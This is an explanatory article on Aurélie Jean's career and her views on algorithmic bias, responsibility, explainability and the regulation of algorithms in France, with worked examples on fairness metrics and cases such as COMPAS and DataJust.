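# Aurélie Jean on algorithmic bias, regulation and public understanding of algorithms in France

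## Aurélie Jean's career, books and basic ideas

Aurélie Jean (born 1982) is a French computational scientist, entrepreneur and author who explains algorithms to people with no training in computer science. An algorithm is a defined series of steps, usually for a computer to carry out, that turns inputs into an answer, a decision or a piece of content. Employers use algorithms to sort job applications, social networks to choose what each user sees, and radiologists to read scans. When the results are wrong or unfair, it is often unclear who should answer for them. Jean has taken part in the French debate on this since 2019, in books, interviews and press columns. The main subjects are where unfair results come from, who is responsible for them, how the law should deal with algorithms, and how much citizens and politicians need to understand.

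### From tyre rubber to mammograms

Jean studied physics and mechanics, then received a doctorate from the École des mines de Paris in February 2009. The thesis, *Étude d'un élastomère chargé, de la nanostructure au macro-comportement*, is about rubber filled with carbon black, which is used in tyres. Michelin funded the work. Tyre makers knew that the amount of filler and the time and speed of mixing changed the rubber's properties, but they still developed their recipes largely by trial and error.

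Jean first built a mathematical model of how the carbon particles cluster and adjusted it to match electron-microscope images of real samples. She then divided simulated blocks of this material into small elements, computed how they respond together to a load, and derived each block's overall stiffness and electrical conductivity. The computed values were too high, and the last chapter discusses possible reasons.

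Jean then moved into medicine, more or less by accident. She recounts in BNP Paribas Personal Finance's *Transcription OTW*, the transcript of a podcast from early 2026, that jobs were scarce in the United States in 2009, but one team was hiring. It was trying to grow heart muscle in the laboratory to replace tissue destroyed by a heart attack. Jean's simulations helped the team understand how the muscle regenerates and sped up the work compared with laboratory tests alone, though it is still basic research.

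The second medical subject was head injury. MIT News' *Modeling shockwaves through the brain* describes a 2014 study in which Jean, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the simulations. The US Army funded the work to learn how dangerous a bomb's shockwave is to a soldier's brain. Most of the evidence came from animals and had to be scaled to humans. Earlier methods scaled it by body mass and assumed that larger animals were safer, a rule taken from research on lung injuries, where it holds. Jean and colleagues simulated the heads of a human, a pig and a rat, exposed each to the same blasts, and compared the pressure inside the skull. Their model included the volume and density of skull, brain and flesh, and the speed at which stress waves travel through each. The results reversed the order predicted by body mass, and humans were more vulnerable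 than pigs or rats because a thinner skull protects a much larger brain.

Aurélie Jean did research in the United States, at MIT and Pennsylvania State University, from 2009 to 2016, according to her Saïd Business School profile page. She then spent two years as a senior software developer at the financial data company Bloomberg. In 2016 she also founded In Silico Veritas, an agency that develops algorithms for clients and advises them on data and simulation.

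Jean's current company, Infra, develops AI for women's preventive medicine. It grew out of a research project that she and a collaborator started in 2020 to detect faint signs of breast cancer in mammograms where a radiologist still sees nothing. Jean says the cancer has usually been developing for two to five years by the time a tumour shows on a mammogram. She co-founded a breast-cancer start-up, DPEEX, in 2021 and Infra in 2023. A second Infra product is meant to estimate a woman's cardiovascular risk from the same mammogram.

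### A teacher with something to sell

Jean both explains AI to the public and earns a living from it. L'Oréal's *2025 Universal Registration Document* lists Jean as chair and chief executive of In Silico Veritas, chair and chief AI officer of Infra, a director of L'Oréal since 2025, and a member of the supervisory board of the broadcaster Arte France and of an advisory council at the Edmond de Rothschild group. Jean also holds seats at several foundations and non-profit bodies, and sat on the supervisory board of Navya, a maker of driverless shuttles, until 2023. Project Syndicate's *Aurélie Jean* adds advisory work for the Boston Consulting Group and outside work for the French education ministry, and Bologna Business School's *Aurelie Jean* mentions that Jean invests and teaches executives.

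None of this is hidden, and some of it bears directly on Jean's argument. In the podcast, Jean says that patients' access to medical AI depends on where they live, that the first obstacle is cost, and that France should rethink how it pays for health care. Infra would stand to gain from that change. Jean openly makes the connection, and calls getting Infra's products into every radiology centre one of the company's own fights. The unequal access may well be real, and a health ministry could measure it without relying on Jean's account. Jean's interest in Infra matters more when it comes to choosing a remedy.

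Jean advises the podcast's listeners to examine the intentions and motives of anyone who talks about AI, and to favour people who work in the field. Both parts of this advice apply to Jean. She has spent years fitting models to medical images and knows things about data that most commentators don't, but she also has reasons to prefer rules that a small company can comply with.

### The books

*De l'autre côté de la machine* (2019) made Jean known to general readers. It is part memoir and part lesson, and the philosopher Gaspard Koenig gave her the idea of writing it. The title plays on *De l'autre côté du miroir*, the French title of Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, and the subtitle describes a scientist's journey "au pays des algorithmes", with Jean in the part of Alice.

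In *La femme et la machine. Aurélie Jean au pays des algorithmes*, the literary scholar Diana Mistreanu collects the passages in which Jean borrows from Alice's story to explain her work. Jean compares the computer she used during her doctorate to Alice's mirror, because it gave access to a virtual world on the other side (p. 73). The purpose of going there is to come back with a better understanding of the real world (p. 70). For example, the structure of rubber at the nanometre scale is hard to study directly, so the researcher builds a virtual copy and experiments on that.

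Jean often teaches through her own mistakes. For instance, she had assumed that the word "algorithm" was Greek, then learned that it is the Latinised name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century Persian mathematician (pages 31 to 34). Mistreanu suspects that Jean exaggerates some of these errors for the story, as autobiographers do. Mistreanu also corrects two factual errors. Six women programmed the early American computer ENIAC, not five, and the insect that became famous as the first computer "bug" was found in 1947, not 1945. These small errors don't undermine Jean's explanations, but they are a reason to check the history before repeating it.

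Syntec Numérique's *De l'autre côté de la machine* (2020), a reading note from the trade association of French digital companies, praises how Jean explains her thesis on rubber to lay readers. It recommends the book, arguing that people who make algorithms should be listened to before people who discuss them from afar. The association's own members make algorithms, so it is a sympathetic reviewer.

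The second main book, *Les algorithmes font-ils la loi?* (2021), turns to legal institutions. Jean asks how people write and apply the law when algorithms are everywhere, what courts already use them for, and whether regulating them is possible. The literal answer to the title is no, because an algorithm has no legal personality before a court and can't make law. But algorithms influence the law and increasingly shape how lawyers and judges practise it. They threaten transparency and fairness when used badly, though Jean thinks good use can help people receive equal treatment. According to the publisher's summary, political leaders, members of parliament and jurists are among those who understand algorithms poorly, and some of them add to the confusion. Jean would rather "tame" algorithms with flexible, forward-looking laws than regulate them in the usual sense.

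The other books need only a line each:

- *L'apprentissage fait la force* (2020) continues the first book's effort to get readers asking realistic questions about technology.
- *Le code a changé* is about love, friendship and sexuality under the influence of social networks and dating applications.
- *Les algorithmes* (2024) is a short introduction in "Que sais-je ?", a long-running series of pocket guides for students and general readers.
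- There is also a science-fiction novel.

### What Jean means by artificial intelligence

*L'intelligence artificielle* (Firmin Le Bodo, Le Hénanff and colleagues, 2025), a special issue of the review of the political party Horizons, includes a long conversation between Jean and Édouard Philippe, the party's leader and a former prime minister. The interviewer first asked both to define AI. Philippe named the mass of data, the speed of processing and the machine's capacity to learn. Jean instead defined AI as a scientific discipline and method for modelling a real-world phenomenon and simulating it automatically on a computer, to answer a question, solve a problem or perform a task. For example, "Is there a dog in this photo?" is a question, forecasting a product's sales over a given period is a problem, and generating a text or an image is a task.

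Neither learning nor intelligence appears in this definition. Jean used almost the same wording in the podcast a year later, where she explained why the word "intelligence" misleads. Its use in this field goes back to a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues for a conference at Dartmouth College on simulating human intelligence. Jean argues that people at that time equated intelligence with the analytical ability that IQ tests measure. Psychologists later distinguished practical, creative and emotional kinds. An AI model is a statistical calculation, so it has only the analytical kind. It can still deal with emotional material once somebody has turned it into a statistical problem. For example, an algorithm fitted on millions of photographs of sad and not-sad faces can detect sadness in a new face without understanding what sadness is.

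Jean's definition is very broad. It would count her thesis on rubber as AI, along with weather forecasts, which most engineers would call numerical simulation. The 1955 proposal was narrower because it was about simulating intelligence, while Jean's definition covers the simulation of any phenomenon. This breadth is convenient for someone whose career began with simulations of rubber, but it also has a real advantage. A reader who thinks of AI as a model of something will ask who built the model, what they left out and which question they meant it to answer. Those questions are easy to forget when AI is described as "intelligence".

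### Finding a dog in a photo

Jean's most useful distinction is between two ways of making an algorithm, and it depends on how much of the logic people write themselves.

Veyrat-Masson (2023), in *Qu'est-ce qu'une norme ?*, starts from the public definition given by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which says that an algorithm describes a series of steps leading from inputs to a result, as a recipe leads from ingredients to a dish. She then draws on Jean to describe explicit algorithms, in which people write out the full logic as equations or rules. They translate a natural phenomenon into mathematics and make assumptions where their knowledge runs out. The blast study fits this description because the researchers wrote the known laws of mechanics into the program.

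For many problems, nobody can write the logic down. Jean's example in her conversation with Philippe is recognising a dog, which people do without effort even though they can't state the rule they are using. A programmer might write one rule that tests an image for the texture of fur and another that tests for a dog's outline. According to Jean, this fails because the rules confuse dogs with cats, wolves, foxes and even human beings. A texture rule loose enough to admit both a poodle and a greyhound will also admit most cats. A stricter shape rule will miss a dog that is curled up asleep, facing the camera or half hidden behind a sofa, so the programmer has to keep adding exceptions.

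The alternative is a learning algorithm, whose logic comes from adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside its calculation, on example data called training data. In Jean's dog example, this data would be millions of photographs, some with a dog and some without, each labeled with the right answer.

In outline, the adjustment works like this. To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers. The algorithm multiplies and adds these numbers together with its parameters and produces a score between 0 (no dog) and 1 (dog). At the start the parameters are arbitrary and the score is worthless. The training program compares the score with the label, calculates which small change in each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and goes on to more photographs. Over the whole collection it is looking for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

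(1/N) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here N is the number of photographs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the score, and L is a penalty that grows as the score gets further from the label. When the average penalty stops falling, the engineers stop changing the parameters and test the algorithm on photographs they kept out of training. Jean notes that the largest language models can have trillions of parameters.

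Jean calls this a revolution within the science, because researchers can now take on problems whose logic they cannot spell out. But the finished algorithm contains no line about fur or ears that anyone could read. This makes explainability, the degree to which people can work out and state the reasons for a result, a problem in its own right. The results also depend heavily on the training data, which Jean describes as the scenarios on which the algorithm will have to give an answer. If the data include no hairless dogs, the parameters have not been fitted to recognize one. A similar gap in data about people can produce algorithmic bias, a systematic error or difference in treatment that disadvantages some group.

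The dog example makes the border between the two kinds of algorithm look sharper than it is. Jean also fitted the parameters in her rubber thesis to microscope images by numerical optimisation, so fitting to data doesn't by itself make an algorithm a learning one. The difference is in what people specify. Jean chose a geometrical description of how particles cluster and used the images only to set the values in it. In the dog example, the programmers choose a very flexible calculation, and everything specific to dogs has to come from the photographs. Many systems lie in between, with some measurements designed by hand and the rest fitted.

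On page 122 of her 2019 book, Jean writes that an algorithm only ever does what people programmed it to do, and she expressly includes learning algorithms. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the dog example, since no programmer could state the rule that the finished algorithm applies. The claim is true in a weaker sense, because people chose the task, the photographs, the labels and the penalty for mistakes. Those choices are enough to give people some responsibility when something goes wrong, but they don't settle how much of the result people could have foreseen.

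## Where algorithmic bias comes from and who is responsible for it

Jean traces algorithmic bias first to the people who make the algorithm. A cognitive bias is a habitual slant in how someone perceives or judges. In ESCP's *Investigating algorithmic bias in tech with Aurélie Jean & Amélia Matar* (2021), the business school's write-up of its podcast, Jean says that everybody has such biases and that they vary with gender, social background, language, culture and religion. People then "transfer those biases to algorithms and things we create in general", which can reinforce discrimination.

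### How a bias gets into an algorithm

The transfer can happen at several points. The philosopher Teresa Numerico reviewed Jean's first book for the Italian newspaper *il manifesto* in *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere* (2021). She separates the biases a programmer adopts knowingly from those that enter unintentionally through the code, the training data or the way people judge the output.

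An employer using software to sort job applications wants to know who would do the job well, but no file records that, so the designer substitutes a question the files can answer, such as who got promoted. This assumes that past promotions went to the best people. The designer then picks the data, such as ten years of staff records, and decides how to measure success, perhaps by how often the software agrees with the company's recruiters. If those recruiters favoured men, software that does the same will score well and nobody will see an error. The software will then treat every application the same way for as long as the company uses it, whereas a biased recruiter affects only the candidates they meet.

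Jean doesn't expect designers to eliminate bias. According to Syntec Numérique, the 2019 book presents biases as inevitable and something to distrust, yet also as the best thing that can happen to a scientist who knows how to recognise them. "Bias" here means any faulty construction that distorts a result, deliberately or not, and isn't limited to unfairness to a group. The rule that scaled blast injuries by body mass would count as a bias. A scientist who notices such a distortion learns which assumption to replace.

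Jean's other remedy is more varied teams, because people with different lives question different assumptions. She told ESCP that everyone has to help build technology that is meant for everyone.

### The cases Jean gives

In an October 2021 interview with Félicité de Maupeou (2021) for the magazine *La Vie*, Jean named no company but described lending and hiring algorithms that critics had denounced as unfavourable to women. She called this the "collateral damage" of tools meant to be useful to as many people as possible.

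In the best-known hiring case, Amazon developed software in 2014 to analyse CVs and trained it on the profiles of people it had hired or promoted over ten years, according to the Canadian science news site Pieuvre.ca. In 2015 the company found that the software clearly preferred men. Isabelle Collet, quoted by the Université de Genève, objects to calling the AI sexist. In her view, Amazon's personnel policy was sexist and the AI served as a scapegoat.

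Bias in lending is harder to judge when no lender is named. A lender that leaves sex out of the inputs could still be discriminating, since part-time work or gaps in employment can carry much of the same information. Université Laval's *Trois questions sur les biais de genre liés à l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), based on an interview with the management professor Gaëlle Falcon, reports that women often face discrimination when organisations use AI to decide on jobs and credit.

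The Facebook case dates from September 2021. As Jean told it to de Maupeou, some users had watched videos showing Black people, and the system then gave them the option to keep seeing "videos about primates". Jean used the case to argue for testing before release, but did not say which step had failed. Too few dark-skinned faces in the training data could explain such an error, as could a test that counted it as only one mislabelled video among thousands.

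Jean's medical example involves doctors' knowledge rather than an algorithm. She said in the BNP Paribas Personal Finance podcast that researchers had studied the symptoms of heart attacks in men and assumed that women had the same ones. According to Jean, men tend to feel pain in the chest and left arm, while women tend to feel it in the jaw and have nausea. She said that emergency departments therefore missed heart attacks in women, and that some women never went to hospital because they did not recognise their symptoms. Jean overstates the difference, because chest pain is the most common symptom in women too, though they more often have other symptoms alongside it. Her example is still relevant to algorithms because one trained on hospital records from that period could easily reproduce the gap that human practice created.

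### The designer's mind or the data

In most of these cases, the bias seems to come more from the records the programmers used than from their prejudices. The Amazon case could have happened even if the programmers had no preference for men.

Cowgill and coauthors tested this question directly in an experiment that MIT IDE's *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* summarises. They randomly assigned programmers to different working conditions, then measured how their algorithms' prediction errors varied with those conditions and with the programmers' demographic attributes. Biased training data accounted for more of the bias than biased programmers did, but the programmers mattered too, because data, effort and incentives affect one another. Jean therefore identifies a real cause of bias, though probably not the largest one.

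Some causes belong to neither group. In *Algorithmes*, Bertail, Bounie and colleagues (2019) sort biases into cognitive, statistical and economic ones. Their examples include automated advertisements for science and technology jobs in the United States, which men saw more often than women. A system that buys the cheapest advertising space could produce this result if advertising to women costs more, even if nobody involved was prejudiced against women in science.

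Jean could reply that people also choose the data. That argument works well for Amazon's CVs but less well for language models, whose developers collect more text than anyone could read. Léa Deleris and Rim Tehraoui note in an opinion piece for the bank BNP Paribas that company publications mention men ten times as often as women. They conclude that in such cases the bias comes mainly from society's prejudices, which the training process picks up, rather than from poorly selected data.

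Bias of this sort was still present in widely used products in 2026. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, reports that users had noticed getting very different answers from Google's Gemini and AI Mode to the same request depending on the nationality it mentioned. Saying that they were with an Algerian could produce an alarmist answer. Imperatrice repeated the test on several models and with several origins, using the simple and sound method of changing one word and comparing the answers. An informal test by a news site can't establish how often ordinary users get such answers, but it does show that the problem did not disappear as the models improved.

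### A good score can hide a gap

Jean's heart-attack case can be turned into a small calculation. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a hospital has a rule for spotting heart attacks from patients' symptoms. It detects 80% of heart attacks in men and 50% in women. The developers test it on 1,000 past heart attacks, 900 in men and 100 in women:

(0.80 × 900) + (0.50 × 100) = 720 + 50 = 770

The rule found 770 of 1,000, a score of 77%. That score is close to the men's figure because nine out of ten test cases are men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same rule would score 65%.

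The single score also gives developers a bad incentive. Suppose a change to the rule raises detection in men to 81% and lowers it in women to 42%. The rule now finds 729 men and 42 women, 771 in all. The total has gone up, so a developer who looks only at that number will accept the change. A learning algorithm that minimises its average error over the same cases will tend to make the same trade-off.

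Reporting the two groups separately reveals the problem, since the rule misses one man in five and one woman in two. This comparison requires enough cases. With 100 women, chance alone could move the women's figure by about ten percentage points either way, far less than the 30-point gap. With only 10 women, five misses would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

Even a careful test by group can overstate how well the rule works. Suppose that doctors sent another 25 women home without diagnosing their heart attacks. The records don't list these women as heart attack patients, so the test leaves them out. If the rule would have missed them as well, its true detection rate for women is 50 out of 125, or 40%. Finding that out requires new medical research, which more testing on the old records can't replace.

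### Who answers for the result

Jean divides responsibility among several parties. In the podcast, she points out that some people design AI models, others own them and others use them.

Designers' duty includes refusing some work. Jean told de Maupeou that during the head-injury research she rejected data from a group she knew ran its animal experiments without an ethical framework. She also turned down a project involving nearly personal customer data, and she will not work on autonomous weapons. She added that engineers lack training in ethics and that she received none herself until she was 27.

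Owners decide what a tool is for and how it earns money. Jean had some hope that ethical companies would win customers and push the others to follow, but told de Maupeou that this had not happened. The companies are few and large, and an ethical stance is too great an economic risk for them. She concluded that self-regulation doesn't work and that states have to step in.

Jean also holds users responsible, because someone can misuse even a well-designed tool. When people complain that platforms steal their private lives, she tells them to start by not posting their private lives. She doesn't think this is enough. Speaking about the environmental cost of digital tools, she said that individual effort has no real effect on a global scale unless states act.

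Jean deliberately leaves the algorithm itself off this list. In the 2019 book, which Mistreanu quotes at length, she warns that saying algorithms "learn" or "decide" leads people to treat them as beings that can take responsibility (pages 126 and 127). In *Algorithms are neither good nor bad, they're what we make them*, a 2022 interview with The Agility Effect whose title comes from a phrase of hers, she reminds readers that there is a human being behind each algorithm. On this view, we should fear what people intend to do with AI, not AI itself.

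A recent French case illustrates her point. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that former employees of a start-up in Alsace accuse it of using AI to develop recruitment software that discriminated against women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies the accusation. If it is true, the software did what somebody wanted it to do, and blaming the technology would make little sense.

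But bad intentions explain few of Jean's own examples. Amazon's software could prefer men, and emergency doctors could miss women's heart attacks, without anyone wishing women harm. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), defines the term by unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal outcomes, regardless of intent. Jean's theory of unconscious bias gives at least as much reason to worry about well-meaning people who don't check their results as about people with bad intentions.

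Naming who is responsible also doesn't settle how large each one's share is. In the invented hospital, the designers used the only records they had, the managers bought a rule with a 77% score, the doctors trusted it, and the health ministry never asked for results by sex. Each can blame another. Shared responsibility will have little effect unless someone has a definite duty, such as testing before release.

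### Recommendation algorithms and the attention business

Recommendation algorithms, which choose what content or people to show a user, are a good test of this division. In the podcast, Jean described a loop in which users like and share a photo of a face more than one of a landscape, so the algorithm gives the face more prominence and it becomes more popular still. Users respond by staging themselves more.

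*Le code a changé* applies this loop to love and friendship. Jean takes up Stendhal's idea of "crystallisation", in which people perfect someone in their imagination and desire that person more, and argues that posed and filtered pictures intensify it. Such pictures can also damage the viewer's confidence. She also says that classes, religions and ethnic groups mix less on social networks and dating applications than outside them. She gave no figures for this in the podcast, and the comparison is hard to establish because people offline also tend to meet others from their own school, workplace and neighbourhood.

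A filter bubble forms when a user sees only what people in the same category already enjoy. Jean told de Maupeou that technical means exist to avoid this, but that the networks' business model feeds on it. A simplified ranking formula makes both halves of the claim concrete. Suppose a platform orders posts by

score = E + λD

where E is the predicted chance that the user will engage with the post, D measures how different it is from the user's usual content, and λ is a weight that the engineers choose. With λ at zero, only engagement counts. Raising λ moves unfamiliar posts up the page, which is not difficult to program. But the platform sells its users' attention to advertisers. If unfamiliar posts hold people for less time, every increase in λ costs money.

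The designers' cognitive biases explain very little about filter bubbles. The owner's source of income explains much more, and Jean accordingly says that regulation should start from the business model. Her argument takes the strength of the bubbles as settled, though that is a separate question.

The role of "the designer" is also less clear than it sounds. Roth and Poiroux (2022) interviewed about thirty developers of recommendation algorithms and found that the code keeps changing as the platform observes its users. Users' clicks influence the changes developers make later, so no one person designs the whole algorithm in advance.

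Jean wants users to understand recommendation algorithms and the bubble effect so that they can keep a healthy distance. In *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2024 note for France's digital council, the philosopher Anne Alombert doubts that it is reasonable to control what citizens do before limiting the power of the platforms. She wants the state to change how platforms work, including by giving citizens a say in recommendation algorithms. Her argument is stronger on this point, because understanding an algorithm does not let users change it.

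### Numerico's objection about power

Numerico agrees that programmers are responsible for the prejudices they put into code, but she thinks this is not enough. Automated systems are rigid and opaque by nature, and people define their categories far from where the effects appear, for example in an insurance premium, a course of treatment or a parole decision. The technology also serves those who control it, often a small, close-knit group of white men from the best English-speaking private universities. Interests usually conflict in real life, and when they do, there may be no optimal solution for an algorithm to find. Handing over the decision is then a poor strategy, even if the programmers are moral and well informed. Numerico finds that Jean sometimes falls back on a refined form of technological solutionism, the belief that better technology will solve social problems.

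This bears on Jean's preference for diverse teams. Numerico argues that diversity would require companies to take other ways of thinking seriously and recognise that people's situations differ, and that it can't be a Silicon Valley hiring project. A platform that depends on attention would still have a reason to keep λ low, even with a more diverse team.

Jean's best reply is that she doesn't hold only programmers responsible. Seven months after the review, in the interview with de Maupeou, she blamed the economic weight of a few large companies and called for state intervention. She also said that using algorithms to predict future criminals is dangerous, partly because a judge can't in practice confirm or reject the algorithm's suggestion. This is close to Numerico's own position. A hospital can also find out which patients its rule is missing by testing the rule on each group, but not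 by analysing power. Human doctors missed women's heart attacks when they made every decision themselves, so removing the algorithm would not have helped those women.

The reply works for diagnosis, where everyone wants to find the heart attacks, but it is weaker for hiring, insurance or parole, where people disagree about what a good decision is. Others are still pursuing Numerico's line of criticism. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, discusses a new book by the researcher Ben Green, who wants data scientists to move from measuring fairness to changing the structures that produce inequality.

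### When measures of fairness conflict

The other objection is mathematical and would hold even if no designer were prejudiced. It became prominent through COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *L'équité dans la machine* (Benbouzid, 2022) recounts how journalists at ProPublica found that the software's false positives and false negatives were unevenly distributed, disadvantaging ethnic minorities. Its maker, Northpointe, responded with a different measure, under which predictions should be equally accurate for each group.

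An invented example shows why both sides can have a point. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. A rule flags some people as high risk.

| Version of the rule | Group | Reoffenders flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Flagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
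| Equal error rates | B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Equal meaning of a flag | A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Equal meaning of a flag | B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

With equal error rates, a flag is much less reliable for people in group B. If flags are equally reliable for both groups, harmless people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as harmless people in group B.

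The conflict is general. If p is the base rate, d the share of reoffenders flagged and f the share of others wrongly flagged, then the share of flagged people who reoffend is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Even if d and f are the same for both groups, the result changes with p. The rule can satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or it never wrongly flags anyone. Benbouzid notes that researchers including Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved a theorem on this incompatibility in 2016. Another common measure, an equal proportion of flags in each group, conflicts with both versions in the table.

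The base rates are also open to dispute, because police find more crime where they patrol more. Benbouzid reports that developers at PredPol, a company that predicts crime to guide patrols, acknowledge that biased predictions can feed back into the data and reinforce the unequal pattern of arrests.

Jean can answer that people are still responsible because somebody chooses the measure, which is what she has said about algorithms all along. The theorem also doesn't make every gap unavoidable, since the hypothetical hospital could find more of the women's heart attacks by studying their symptoms better. An algorithm can also make visible a choice that a recruiter or judge would leave unstated. For this reason, some of the researchers Benbouzid discusses expect algorithms to make discrimination easier to detect.

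A careful and diverse team can't be relied on to arrive at the fair result, because experts themselves disagree about which measure of fairness to use. Benbouzid writes that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt favours equal opportunity, which compares error rates, while legal scholars at Oxford find that European case law comes closer to comparing outcomes between groups, with allowance for relevant circumstances. In 2012, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues proposed that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar treatment. They expected the standard of similarity to come from outside the design team, for instance from a regulator or a civil rights organisation. Designers would then be responsible for meeting the standard and reporting any gaps, and the regulator would have to defend the choice of standard in public.

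## How Jean would regulate algorithms

Jean thinks the law should regulate how people develop, test and use algorithms. "You can't regulate an algorithm", she told Preligens (2021), a French company that makes AI for military intelligence, because often nobody can evaluate one completely. For example, no inspector could test a dog detector on every possible photograph, but an inspector can ask which photographs the developers used, what they tested before release and what the customer uses the detector for.

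Jean had given up on self-regulation, and she told de Maupeou that the engineers and researchers around her also wanted rules and that some large companies were asking states for them. Her example was Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who called in Paris in 2019 for rules on hateful content. Jean saw no hypocrisy in this. That is a generous reading, because Facebook can afford compliance far more easily than a start-up can and may profit from rules even if its request is sincere.

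In the same interview, Jean called for good development practices, tests before use and compulsory explainability calculations. She did not want to slow innovation, because France would fall behind and miss the benefits. She argued that the new duties would save time overall, since developers would no longer have to repair errors after a scandal. But they save that time only on errors that would have caused a scandal. A lender whose software refuses too many women does not have to repair it until somebody notices, so testing only adds to its costs, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory.

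Jean also doesn't blame regulation for Europe's lag in AI. Philippe, in the editorial of the Horizons special issue, blames excessive rules, among other things. When an interviewer asked Jean how Europe could compete, she talked about better-targeted public money, shared data, skilled immigrants and energy (Firmin Le Bodo and colleagues). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that the real obstacles are underfunding, separate national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure.

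### What an explainability calculation does

Jean accepts that nobody can fully explain a learning algorithm, and thinks it would be a pity to give up those that detect brain tumours. She wants developers to recover as much of an algorithm's logic as they can. According to Preligens, her book describes calculations for the data before training, for the training itself and for the finished algorithm.

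One of the simplest methods for a finished algorithm is to change one input and watch the result. Suppose a lender's software gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender accepts scores of 0.50 or more. An applicant gets 0.46. The developer runs the same file again several times, changing one thing each time (the numbers are invented):

| Input changed | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
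| Monthly income, from €2,000 to €2,200 | 0.48 | +0.02 |
| Career break, from 14 months to none | 0.57 | +0.11 |
| Postcode, to the next district | 0.46 | 0 |

If f is the software's calculation, x the original file and x′ the file with one input changed, the effect is

f(x′) − f(x)

This applicant would have got the loan without the career break. Women take more such breaks than men, so the developer now has a reason to compare refusals by sex. The calculation can't replace that comparison, because it concerns one applicant and doesn't show whether the rule is fair.

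The method can also miss a cause. Suppose the software refuses anyone who has had a long career break or has paid pension contributions for less than eight years, and an applicant has both problems. Changing either input alone still leads to a refusal, so the method measures an effect of zero for each, although these two inputs are the whole reason for the refusal. The developer could change two inputs at a time, but with 50 inputs there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Some changes also produce people who can't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the software's score for them means little.

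Changing a single pixel in an image has almost no effect on an algorithm's output, so developers cover one patch at a time. If the score for a mammogram drops when they cover a corner, the algorithm was reacting to something in that corner, but they still have to find out what. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the algorithm's outputs for them. People can read the formula, but it is a second model that only approximates the algorithm near that case.

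Some medical researchers would not make any of this compulsory. Nathalie Thilly, interviewed by the Centre de Compétences IA en Santé (2022), finds an explanation reassuring but sees no obligation to provide one if the model has been shown to be reliable. This is a serious objection, since patients care more about a correct diagnosis than about a readable formula. But a reliability test only shows how well a model works for patients like those tested. A detector that reacts to a label one hospital prints on scans of its sickest patients would do very well there and fail elsewhere. Covering patches of the image could reveal this before another hospital bought the detector. This supports Jean's view that developers should have to run such calculations, though it doesn't show that a plausible explanation proves an algorithm is good.

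### Face recognition in the street and at the border

Jean warned de Maupeou against "ideological" bans on principle and gave face recognition as an example. In the street it creates a risk of mass surveillance, but she considers it harmless at customs, where it checks travellers against their biometric passports.

The two uses also differ in how many comparisons the software makes. A passport gate compares one face with one photograph, while a street camera looking for wanted people compares every passer-by with everyone on a list. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. An impostor at the gate then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. If 50,000 people walk past the camera and the list has 1,000 names, the software makes 50 million comparisons and produces about 5,000 false matches. Police would set a stricter threshold to reduce that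 number, but would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

Calling the gate "harmless" is still an overstatement. If it fails more often for dark-skinned travellers, they will have to queue for an officer more often than others. But the comparison supports Jean's main point, because a ban on face recognition as a technique would treat both uses the same way.

### DataJust and crime prediction

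Jean told de Maupeou that using an algorithm to estimate compensation for physical injuries was an interesting idea because it could reduce differences between regions, provided that the judge always made the final decision. The French justice ministry's DataJust project had this aim. She gave software that predicts crime zones and future criminals as an example of a dangerous use.

The distinction makes sense. A judge can compare a suggested sum with the medical report and similar rulings, but cannot check software's prediction that someone will commit a crime, because nothing has happened yet.

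A decree of March 2020 gave the ministry two years to develop DataJust. *DataJust* (2022), the closing presentation by the ministry's Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, describes how the team collected injury rulings from 2017 to 2019. Six lawyers marked up the injuries, the types of loss, and the sums that victims claimed, defendants offered and judges awarded. A data scientist then worked on software to extract the same information automatically.

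The sums were hard to use because they didn't always reflect the full harm. Suppose a patient suffers €100,000 of harm, but the hospital's mistake deprived the patient of only a 40% chance of avoiding it. The court awards €40,000. Software that reads only the final figure will value this injury at €40,000 and undervalue the next victim's claim. Shared liability and a victim's own fault distort the figures in the same way. The team entered the full amount by hand in some of these cases. Some rulings also omitted the victim's date of birth or included types of loss that the standard classification doesn't contain.

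DataJust failed three months after Jean praised it. The ministry abandoned the project on 13 January 2022, according to a report by *Acteurs Publics* relayed by ActuIA, a French AI news site. Studying and preventing bias required too much work, and the data left out first-instance rulings, so they covered only disputes that had gone to appeal. Two weeks before the project ended, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had upheld the decree against a challenge by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The ministry concluded in June 2022 that it could not guarantee fully reliable results and that the project still needed a lot of human supervision. In the written question *Justice prédictive DataJust*, Hetzel asked the minister what the project had cost and raised reports that the ministry wanted to keep the data.

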